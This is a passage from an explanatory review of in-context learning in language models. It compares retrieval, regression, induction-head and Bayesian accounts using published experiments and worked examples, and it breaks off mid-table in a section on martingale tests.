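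Chollet drew a firmer conclusion in December 2024, arguing in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a system that can only "memorize, fetch, apply" may reach any level of skill on tasks its training covers, but cannot pick up new skills on the fly. He contrasted such systems with OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before answering. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet speculates that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning for one that solves the task. The model would then do the search instead of the user, though not within a single forward pass.

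### A theorem about identifying tasks

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, formalize retrieval. Like Xie and colleagues, they assume that the prompt's task is one of the hidden tasks mixed in the training text, but they allow some error in training. They prove that for any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, a finite number of demonstrations is enough to bring the model's error rate within $\epsilon$ of the best possible classifier's, with probability at least $1-\delta$. That number grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

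As in Xie and colleagues' proof, the relative weight of each rival task shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Once nearly all the weight is on the right task, the model ranks the possible labels for the query almost as that task does, so it picks the label the task favours unless another is almost equally likely. Even the best classifier is often wrong in those close cases, so the model's mistakes there add little to the gap between their error rates.

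The theorem still holds for prompts with randomly flipped labels. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

However, this robustness is largely built into the assumptions. The proof requires the tasks to be far enough apart:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}} > 8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average evidence that one demonstration gives against the closest rival, $c_2$ is a lower bound on the probability that any task assigns to any token, and $c_1$, which is at most 1, measures how independent the text on either side of a line break is. A label is a single token, so it can contribute at most $\log(1/c_2)$ of evidence. The condition requires each demonstration to provide more than eight times that much on average, so the rest must come from the inputs. With an alphabet of 100 characters, $c_2$ is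 at most 1/100, so each demonstration must provide more than 53 bits on average.

That condition might be realistic for distinguishing film reviews from legal contracts, but "double" and "square" can never meet it because they take the same inputs and differ only in their labels. The theorem therefore doesn't cover prompts where the rule can be inferred only from the labels, which matter most to the program account. Wies and colleagues also leave open what happens with tasks that are missing from the training mixture.

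### What wrong labels do

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much the labels in demonstrations matter. They used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, and 26 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions. They tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

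In some cases, even labels that were all wrong did little harm. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, although it lost nearly 10 points on classification. Other changes to the prompt did more damage. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly from inputs. Prompts that no longer paired inputs with labels were mostly no better than prompts without demonstrations.

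This is roughly what one would expect if the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it has already learned. A film review followed by "positive" indicates sentiment analysis, even if the review is scathing. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. They add that the models did learn in a looser sense, by adapting to the kind of text, the set of labels and the format.

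Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hide large differences between datasets. They tested GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels they corrupted, so it would fall by about 31 points if all the labels went from correct to wrong. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest slope was on a hate speech dataset, where accuracy fell by about 80 points when all the labels were wrong.

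On most of the datasets where labels hardly mattered, the models did little better than chance even with correct labels. They had little accuracy to lose, so some of their apparent robustness to wrong labels reflected poor performance. Many of Min and colleagues' results also came from a "channel" method, which scores each label by how probable the input is given that label. Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes models less sensitive to wrong labels.

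Label imbalance partly explains the steepest slopes that Yoo and colleagues found. In datasets where one label is much more common than the others, corrupting the labels also changes how often each one appears. When the researchers balanced the labels in the prompts for these datasets, the slopes fell but still averaged 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J. On the whole, they successfully rebut the claim that labels barely matter, but they don't undermine the finding that a prompt with unreliable labels can still be much better than no demonstrations.

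### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that ordinary prompts mix together. A model that learns a mapping needs to know which label goes with which input, whereas one that only recognises a task uses the inputs and labels but not their pairing, so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change its prediction. Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels. To measure learning, they kept the correct pairing but replaced the label words with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, and removed any description of the task. They also varied which number stood for which class from prompt to prompt, because they had found that models already associate "0" with "negative".

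They ran both tests on 16 datasets with models from three families: GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, performance was roughly the same across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance with 8 demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models improved with more of them. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the symbols as with ordinary labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

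The two abilities may also compete. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both during training and found that in-context learning was worse when they competed more strongly.

So large models do use the pairing, which the simplest form of retrieval can't explain, but they don't need to learn much from it. If a model recognises that a prompt is about sentiment, there are only two ways to assign 0 and 1 to "positive" and "negative", so the pairs have to supply just one bit of information. With six classes there are 720 possible assignments, and specifying one still takes less than 10 bits. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to a concept it already has.

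Flipped labels are a tougher test because they contradict the labels' ordinary meaning, and they reveal more than random labels about whether a model weighs hypotheses. Suppose a learner considers two rules, normal sentiment labels and reversed ones, and assumes that each label follows the true rule 90% of the time. If half of 32 labels are correct, the evidence for the two rules is equal, and the learner should keep its prior. A Bayesian learner with a strong prior for the normal labels would therefore perform well with random labels. If all 32 labels are flipped, the evidence favours the reversed rule by a factor of $9^{32}$, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$, so almost any learner that has the reversed rule in its hypothesis space should switch to it.

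Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this test with 16 demonstrations per class on six two-class tasks. They flipped the labels in the prompt but scored answers against the true ones, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Reversing all of its original answers would have given 9.7%, so it followed the new mapping for most answers but not all. Even with 175 billion weights, GPT-3 fell only to about chance, which suggests that size was not the only factor.

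Further training on instructions made Google's PaLM models better at using unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar", with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest. But when all the labels were flipped, none of the instruction-trained versions scored below chance, while PaLM without this training scored as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the training strengthens a model's use of a label's ordinary meaning more than its ability to learn a new mapping.

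The small models behaved as if "reversed sentiment" were missing from their list of tasks. The large ones either had it on the list or could assemble it from sentiment and negation, and the experiment doesn't show which. The second explanation seems more plausible, since reversed sentiment labels must be rare in training text. Assembling a task from others is already a small step from retrieval towards building programs.

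### When a network goes beyond its training tasks

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text, so it's hard to show that a model has performed a task that isn't among them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on tasks they generated themselves. Each task $w$ and each input $x$ was a vector of eight numbers, and the input's label was $w \cdot x$ plus noise. The researchers drew $M$ task vectors at random, trained a transformer only on those, and tested it on new ones with up to 16 examples per prompt.

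They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first considers only the $M$ training tasks and estimates the prompt's task as a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Each weight $p_i$ is the posterior of task $i$, starting from equal priors, so this is the three-rule calculation with $M$ rules and noisy labels. The other predictor is ridge regression, which is optimal if any vector could be the task and small ones are likelier than large ones:

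$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, $y$ contains their labels, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The list of training tasks doesn't appear in this formula.

A case with one number per task shows how differently the two behave. Suppose training covered only the slopes 1 and 3, but the prompt's slope is 2.2, every input is 1 and every label happens to be exactly 2.2. With a noise variance of 0.25, the estimates are:

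| Demonstrations | Finite list | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.07 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.17 |

With more evidence, the finite-list predictor assigns a higher probability to the nearest task on its list, which is the wrong one. Ridge regression penalizes large values, so its estimate starts too low and then approaches 2.2.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the finite-list predictor, doing almost perfectly on tasks they had seen and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks, $M$, grew, they behaved more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the finite-list predictor with the same $M$. More training on each task brought the transformer closer to the finite-list predictor when $M$ was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when $M$ was above it.

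Raventós and colleagues also tested the transformer on tasks that lay between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, it did as badly at the midpoint as the finite-list predictor. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression. To test whether the transformer had simply stored its tasks imprecisely, they blurred the finite list so that each task covered a small region around it, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. This result is inconsistent with a simple version of Chollet's continuous database, in which the network fetches something near a stored entry, but his general idea is loose enough to allow for it.

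The result also complicates the argument from log loss, which applies to the squared error used here too. The finite-list predictor has the lowest possible training loss, and the transformer could solve new tasks only because it did not reach that minimum. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the transformer's behaviour non-Bayesian, though ridge regression is Bayesian under a wider prior.

Why would training favour a predictor with a higher loss? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade between fit and complexity. They call the two predictors memorizing and generalizing, and treat a trained network as a weighted mixture of them. The log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

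$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is, after a scaling that depends on the network. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how fast evidence builds up during training.

The memorizing predictor has to store every task. With eight numbers per task, 64 tasks need 512 numbers and 32,768 tasks need 262,144, while the ridge formula stays the same length. The memorizing predictor's complexity penalty therefore grows with the number of tasks. Early in training this penalty dominates, and the network generalizes. If there are few enough tasks, the better fit from memorizing eventually outweighs the penalty, and the network switches to it and loses its ability to solve new tasks. Researchers had observed this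 loss in earlier experiments.

With only three fitted constants, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in their transformers' outputs in regression, and it did about as well in a task about drawing balls from urns. They also dispute part of the earlier result, because in their experiments networks with many training tasks still drifted slowly towards memorizing. The threshold may therefore partly reflect how long Raventós and colleagues trained. The time networks took to switch to memorizing grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, so the switch could be irrelevant in practice.

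The fit is impressive, but the settings were simple enough for the researchers to know both candidate predictors in advance. They also estimated complexity by compressing code and data, which is a crude measure of what is hard for a transformer to learn. Because the preference for simplicity acts during training, it doesn't imply that the network favors shorter rules when it processes a prompt.

### Is retrieval a rival to hypothesis search?

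The finite-list predictor is the posterior predictive with the training tasks as its hypotheses. When the demonstrations are strong evidence for one task, that task gets almost all the weight, so averaging over the list gives almost the same predictions as retrieving that task alone. As an account of a model's predictions, retrieval is therefore a special case of weighing hypotheses, and evidence that a model retrieves is not evidence against the behavioural claim.

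The two accounts therefore still differ only over new combinations of stored skills. A model that had 100 basic operations and could chain any three would have a million programs, most of which it would never have seen in training. These programs also form a finite list, but if "retrieval" included building new ones, the term would no longer exclude anything. It seems better to reserve it for tasks that training stored whole. By that standard, most of the benefit of demonstrations in Min and colleagues' experiments looks like retrieval, and handling flipped labels probably requires a little more than that.

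A network that goes beyond its list of training tasks isn't necessarily searching, however. Ridge regression can recover a vector that no training task used by calculating its estimate directly from the demonstrations, without generating or rejecting any candidates.

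## The case for regression and similarity instead of hypotheses

According to the regression and similarity accounts, in-context learning usually works like ridge regression. The network applies the same numerical procedure to the demonstrations whether the task is familiar or new, multiplying and adding numbers that it computes from the prompt.

The best evidence for this view comes from small transformers that researchers trained only on numerical examples.

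### Learning linear functions from a prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. For each prompt, they drew a random vector $w$ of 20 numbers and gave every random input $x$ the label $w \cdot x$. The network had to predict each label from the pairs before it. They trained it on about 32 million different vectors and tested it on new ones.

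The standard way to fit a linear function is least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error. On data without noise, it recovers $w$ exactly from 20 examples. The transformer came close, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. If it had stored all 32 million training vectors and used the best one for each prompt, its error would have been about 0.2. The transformer also did far better than averaging the labels of the nearest demonstrations.

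The same training method worked for more complicated functions. One network learned random decision trees, which apply four yes-or-no tests to an input and output a number. After 100 examples its error was 0.12, while XGBoost, a popular program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when the researchers simplified the inputs for it. These trees do not fit neatly into the regression account, because each one is a short program made of nested if-statements. Garg and colleagues did not identify the algorithm their network used to learn the trees, so their results show that a forward pass can learn new functions, but not that it always does so by regression.

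In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the algorithm transformers use to learn linear functions in context. They compared transformers with several textbook methods on inputs of eight numbers. A 16-layer network's predictions were closest to those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and one-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though that match was poor.

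With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit the data perfectly. The 16-layer network's predictions matched the function with the smallest weights, which is the conventional least-squares solution. With added noise, its predictions matched ridge regression with exactly the Bayes-optimal penalty for that amount of noise. These networks therefore predict as if they weighted every linear function by its posterior probability, and the behavioural claim requires only that.

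Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a network trained on inputs of four numbers. Using a small auxiliary network, they recovered the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, from around layer 7, and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. This suggests that the network builds a fitted function before it answers. They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show that the network uses these quantities.

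### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

One step of gradient descent needs only the sum of each input times its label. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer can carry out that step exactly.

Suppose inputs and labels are single numbers and the learner fits $f(x) = wx$. Its loss on the demonstrations is

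$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

and the slope of the loss is $\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. Gradient descent moves $w$ against the slope by an amount proportional to a step size $\alpha$. If $w$ starts at zero, the slope is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step gives

$$w = \alpha \sum_i y_i x_i$$

With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the learned weight is 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2. The fitted function is "double", and its answer to the query 3 is 6. (von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the demonstrations instead of summing it, so their step size for this example would be 0.4.)

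Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt. For each demonstration, an attention layer computes a key and a value. It multiplies the key by a vector computed from the query, and the result determines how much of the value to pass on. In linear attention, the output is simply the sum of the values weighted in this way. Suppose the layer's weights make each key equal to the input $x_i$, each value equal to $\alpha y_i$, and the vector from the query equal to the query itself, $x_q$. The output is then

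$$\sum_i \alpha\, y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

In the example, this gives 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, the same answer. The numbers 3 and 6 in the brackets are the query multiplied by the inputs 1 and 2, and they measure how similar each input is to the query. Each label is weighted in proportion to that similarity. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing.

The answers have to agree, because the two formulas differ only in where the brackets go:

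$$\alpha\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_q = \alpha\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

The learner on the left fits a rule and applies it to the query, while the one on the right compares the query with each demonstration without forming a rule. A learner that tested "double", "add two" and "square" would also answer 6, because only "double" turns 1 into 2. So we can't tell from correct answers alone whether a network fits a rule, compares examples or searches through candidate rules. To distinguish these, we need ambiguous prompts, mistakes characteristic of one method, or evidence from inside the network.

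This kind of vote can give an answer larger than either label in the prompt, because the labels' multipliers, 0.6 and 1.2, sum to more than one. Standard attention adds a step called softmax, which makes the multipliers positive with a sum of one. With keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4, it would give multipliers of about 0.05 and 0.95 and an answer of 3.9. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax attention head (a single attention operation within a layer) could not match gradient descent on their tasks. Two heads did much better, apparently because the network subtracted one from the other.

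More layers allow more steps. If the step size is 0.1, the first step gives a weight of 1 and an answer of 3. The layer can also subtract the current predictions, 1 and 2, from the labels, 2 and 4, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. The next layer weights these errors by similarity in the same way and adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Further layers bring the answer closer to 6. Von Oswald and colleagues consider the similarity description limited because layers after the first weight the remaining errors instead of the original labels.

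To test whether training finds such weights, the researchers trained a linear attention layer on random linear functions, with ten demonstrations per prompt. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling, the layer's weights matched the construction. Its predictions matched one step of gradient descent with the best step size and got worse in the same way on unusually large inputs. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. At least for the single layer, this is unusually strong evidence about the mechanism because the researchers compared weights as well as predictions.

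Most of these experiments combined each input and its label in one token. When the two were in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent. It seemed to use its first layer to copy each label to the position of its input.

### When regression gives a different answer

Given the demonstrations 2→4 and 3→9, the least-squares fit of $f(x) = wx$ has a weight of 35/13, or about 2.7, so it predicts about 13.5 for the query 5. A model that answers 25 must either not be doing regression or be doing it on something other than the raw input.

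The second option is realistic. Transformers have other layers between their attention layers, and von Oswald and colleagues showed that these layers can turn the inputs into features before the regression starts. They used this to explain how a small transformer fits sine waves. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) also combines linear regression with learned features, and reports signs of such mechanisms in trained transformers.

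Suppose the features are $x$ and $x^2$, so the learner fits $ax + bx^2$. The two demonstrations require $2a + 4b = 4$ and $3a + 9b = 9$. The only solution is $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which is "square", so the answer is 25. The learner has found the right rule without trying "double" or "add two", but only because $x^2$ was among its features. It could not have represented "add two", which needs a constant term. The features therefore limit which rules the learner can find, much as the hypothesis space does in the program account, and a regression account that doesn't specify them predicts very little.

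The accounts differ more clearly after a single demonstration. Given only 2→4, the smallest weights that fit are $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.8$, which give 22 for the query 5. The three-rule learner puts all its probability on 10, 7 and 25. A language model's probabilities could in principle distinguish these cases, but the outputs of the networks in the regression experiments could not, because those networks output one number and were trained to minimize squared error. A learner that weighs three rules would also minimize that error by answering with the weighted mean of the rules' predictions.

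### Copying and counting

The regression experiments used networks built for the purpose, but the similarity account also has evidence from language models, which contain attention heads that match and copy tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the next position. The second, called the induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and raises the probability that it comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely.

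The circuit implements a general procedure, because it works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. But literal copying would fail on the translation prompt that ends in "goodbye->", because "bonjour" and "merci" followed the earlier arrows, and a strict induction head would promote those words instead of "au revoir". Olsson and colleagues therefore suggest that large models have fuzzier induction heads, which match similar tokens and predict something similar to what followed them. In a classification task, these heads could look up the labels of similar demonstrations, a mechanism that researchers have also traced in pretrained models.

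"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, just as the models suddenly get better at using context. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when this improvement happened. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers call their overall case circumstantial. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which can reflect many things besides learning a task from demonstrations.

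*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the removal experiments to somewhat larger language models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on artificial token sequences, while a model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. So induction heads are necessary for some prompts, though these sequences are much closer to repeated patterns than to rules like "square".

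A harder test is whether models still match and count when a small program actually produced the prompt. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, generated random finite automata with 4 to 12 states. Each automaton moves between its states at random and emits a symbol with every move. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the network had to predict each next symbol. The test automata were new, so the network could not recall one from training.

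A learner that inferred the automaton would work out which state the automaton was in and predict the next symbol from there. A much simpler method, called a 3-gram model, counts what followed the last two symbols earlier in the prompt. If "nh" appeared four times before and "x" followed it three times, the model gives "x" a probability of about 75%.

The transformers seemed to do something close to counting. In an eight-layer network, two early heads carried information forward from preceding symbols, and a later head attended to whatever had followed the same pair of symbols earlier. Akyürek and colleagues call these n-gram heads. The heads did not seem to favour symbols that the automaton had produced from the same state, though one would expect them to if the network were following the automaton.

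The predictions told a similar story. The researchers measured the distance between pairs of predictors on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap):

| Compared with a 12-layer transformer | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 3-gram counts, reweighted by a small trained network | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that infers an automaton from the prompt | 0.31 |
| True automaton | 0.36 |

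This is some of the best evidence against the program account, because here the hypotheses are programs and a learner would benefit from finding them. But it isn't decisive. The distances cover only the first 100 symbols of each prompt, when even an ideal Bayesian learner would be unsure which automaton it faced, so its predictions would differ from the true automaton's. The researchers could not include that learner in the comparison because there is no known efficient way to compute its predictions. They could also tell whether two positions shared an automaton state better from the transformer's internal activity than from that of other kinds of network. The transformer may therefore represent more of the automaton than its attention patterns suggest.

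Counting also seems to help with ordinary text. When Akyürek and colleagues built n-gram heads into a language model with 340 million weights, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 6.7%.

### Do pretrained models run regression?

Language models learn from text, where neat sequences of inputs and labels are rare. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the regression experiments are therefore weak evidence about them. Some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent, but training on text may not produce them. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues would need more than 99.99% of the entries to be zero in some attention matrices of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion weights. The real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of demonstrations,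 and it is unclear how a pretrained model would adjust to that number.

The order of the demonstrations is another problem for the gradient descent account. In the worked example, swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) leaves the sum unchanged, so gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once gives the same answer in any order. LLaMA's predictions do depend on the order, and across ten orderings of eight demonstrations they varied more than the predictions of gradient descent variants that process examples one at a time. This objection doesn't favour the program account, because exact Bayesian inference over independent demonstrations also ignores their order.

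Shen and colleagues then compared prompting LLaMA with retraining it on the same demonstrations. The two methods changed the model's probabilities in different ways, and prompting was usually more accurate. On a news classification task, retraining on 8 examples gave 42% accuracy. Retraining on 512 examples gave 69%, which was about as accurate as prompting with far fewer examples.

These results are a good reason to reject the broad claim that in-context learning is equivalent to ordinary retraining, but they are weaker evidence against regression inside the network. An internal regression could adjust a small function on top of features the model already has, while retraining on eight examples changes a large network and easily overfits. The researchers also tried retraining only parts of single layers, but they could not test every part that might hold such a function. Von Oswald and colleagues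 had expected their mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

A more general account avoids most of these assumptions. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a context on a transformer block is the same as that of a temporary change to its weights. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the query alone, $a_C$ its output when the context is present, and $W$ the weight matrix that comes next. Ignoring some complications of real transformers, the change is

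$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

With this change, the network gives the same output without the context as the original network gives with it, because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. Suppose these are single numbers, with $W = 3$, $a = 2$ and $a_C = 4$. The context doubles the attention output from 2 to 4, so the next layer computes 3 × 4 = 12. The formula gives $\Delta W = 3$, so without the context the changed weight produces 6 × 2 = 12.

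The network never computes this change. The result is an identity that holds for any context and even for an untrained network, so it would also hold for a model that searched over programs. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes from successive tokens can be written as gradient descent, but they point out that this is true of any sequence of additions. The connection to learning therefore needs other evidence. For linear attention with suitable weights, their formula reduces to one least-squares step. In transformers trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes closely resembled those from retraining on the same examples.

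The exact change depends on the query, so it isn't a rule like "double", which stays the same for every number. But in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found a single weight change that approximated the effect of the demonstrations for many queries at once. They calculated it from up to 100 queries, and when they used enough, it also worked well on new queries. In that small network, at least, most of what the demonstrations contributed could be summarised in a form that applies to any query, though the network may never compute that summary itself.

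## Whether predictions change as Bayesian inference requires

The behavioural claim requires only that a network behave as though it weighed hypotheses, so it could be true of a network that runs regression or copies labels. The claim is still testable, because Bayes' rule determines how quickly a belief should grow as evidence comes in and implies that some changes to a prompt should not affect the prediction.

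### A sudden change from random to repeating

Bigelow and colleagues used coin flips to test how quickly a model's predictions change. They asked GPT-3.5 for a sequence that might come from a fair coin or from some non-random algorithm. The prompt already contained the first flips, which repeated a short pattern such as heads, tails, tails. They then added up the probabilities the model assigned to continuations that kept the pattern. Only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations do, so a fair coin would produce one of them about 5% of the time. No single continuation is correct, so the model can only shift weight between the processes that might have produced the flips.

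With few flips in the prompt, GPT-3.5's continuations looked random. Like people who try to imitate a coin, it avoided long runs of heads or tails. With more flips, it switched to repeating the pattern, and one version of the model eventually gave continuations that matched the pattern a probability close to 1. In a second test, Bigelow and colleagues asked the model whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced the flips. For each of nine patterns, it assigned a high probability to the random process until the sequence reached a certain length, and then quickly switched to assigning a high probability to the non-random algorithm.

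Bigelow and colleagues interpret these sudden changes as model selection. A learner that predicts with only its best hypothesis would switch when the pattern becomes a more probable explanation than the coin. They argue that model averaging would instead produce a gradual change.

But averaging can be quick too. Suppose a learner considers only a fair coin and the repeating pattern, and starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the pattern. The pattern predicts each matching flip with certainty and the coin gives it a probability of one half, so every matching flip doubles the odds:

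| Matching flips | Odds on the pattern | Weight on the pattern, averaging | Weight on the pattern, selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.016 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.13 | 11% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 51% | 100% |
| 13 | 8.2 | 89% | 100% |
| 16 | 66 | 98% | 100% |

Averaging alone takes the learner from about 10% to about 90% in six flips. This would look like a step on a graph that covers 100 flips, like the one for the second test. The prior affects where the step comes but not its width. Bigelow and colleagues illustrate their argument with a prior of 0.25 on the pattern and 0.75 on the coin, and with those numbers averaging passes 90% after five flips.

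They also note that the changes they observed were smooth, and they propose a "soft" form of selection to account for this:

$$P_\tau(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid h)\,\frac{P(h \mid x)^\tau}{\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid x)^\tau}$$

When $\tau$ is 1, this is ordinary averaging, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches selection. In the example, each matching flip now multiplies the odds by $2^\tau$, so the move from 10% to 90% takes about $6.3/\tau$ flips. The number of flips could therefore distinguish averaging from selection, but only if we knew what probabilities the model assigns to flips in a random sequence. If GPT-3.5 gives each matching flip in a random sequence a probability of 60% instead of 50%, averaging needs nearly nine flips. In one case that Bigelow and colleagues show in detail, the change from random-looking flips to repeating heads, tails, tails becomes visible as the prompt grows from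 6 flips to 18, a range easily wide enough for averaging.

So the sudden change is poor evidence for selection, and it doesn't show that the model searches. It is better evidence that support for the pattern builds up multiplicatively, as Bayes' rule requires, and it counts against accounts in which predictions improve a little with each example. Bigelow and colleagues are also right that researchers could easily miss such changes. If the changes come at different points in different prompts, averaging over many prompts makes them look gradual.

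To test whether the change occurs because long repetition distracts the model from its instructions, Bigelow and colleagues added alternating heads and tails after multiple-choice exam questions. On most questions, GPT-3.5 still gave a high probability to an answer letter, even after hundreds of tokens of flips, so repetition doesn't always distract the model. But when the prompt asks for flips, a copying circuit such as an induction head could still produce the change without representing the pattern as a program.

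### Invented data should not change a belief

How quickly a model's predictions change depends on its prior and its notion of randomness, which nobody can observe directly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used tests that depend much less on either. The tests apply to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information.

Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whom have reported whether their headache went away. The order in which they reported should not affect the conclusion about the drug. Now suppose a language model reads the first 50 results and makes up the other 50 one at a time, adding each to its prompt. Some invented trials will go better than others, but the invented results contain no new information about the drug. The model's predictions should therefore have the martingale property: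 averaged over many invented trials, its prediction for the next real patient should be the same as before it invented any.

The two coins from the log-loss argument show why a Bayesian learner's prediction stays the same on average when the next flip is sampled from that prediction. One coin lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and after one head the learner gives heads a probability of 68%. The sampled flip therefore has a 68% chance of being heads, which would raise the prediction to 76.5%, and a 32% chance of being tails, which would lower it to 50%. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before.

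Any learner that is Bayesian about exchangeable data has the martingale property, whatever its prior. This means its average prediction does not drift as it conditions on data it generated itself. If a model's average prediction does drift, the model has changed its belief because of data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination. A clear violation therefore rules out every Bayesian learner of this kind.

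They ran two checks on the values that a model generated. The first compared the average of the early values with the average of the later ones. The second tested whether a value was as closely related to distant successors as to near ones, as it should be in exchangeable data. The models were Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion weights each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. A model failed a check if its result fell outside the range that an exact Bayesian predictor produced under the same procedure.

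| Data | Values in the prompt | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly passed; GPT-4 was the main exception |
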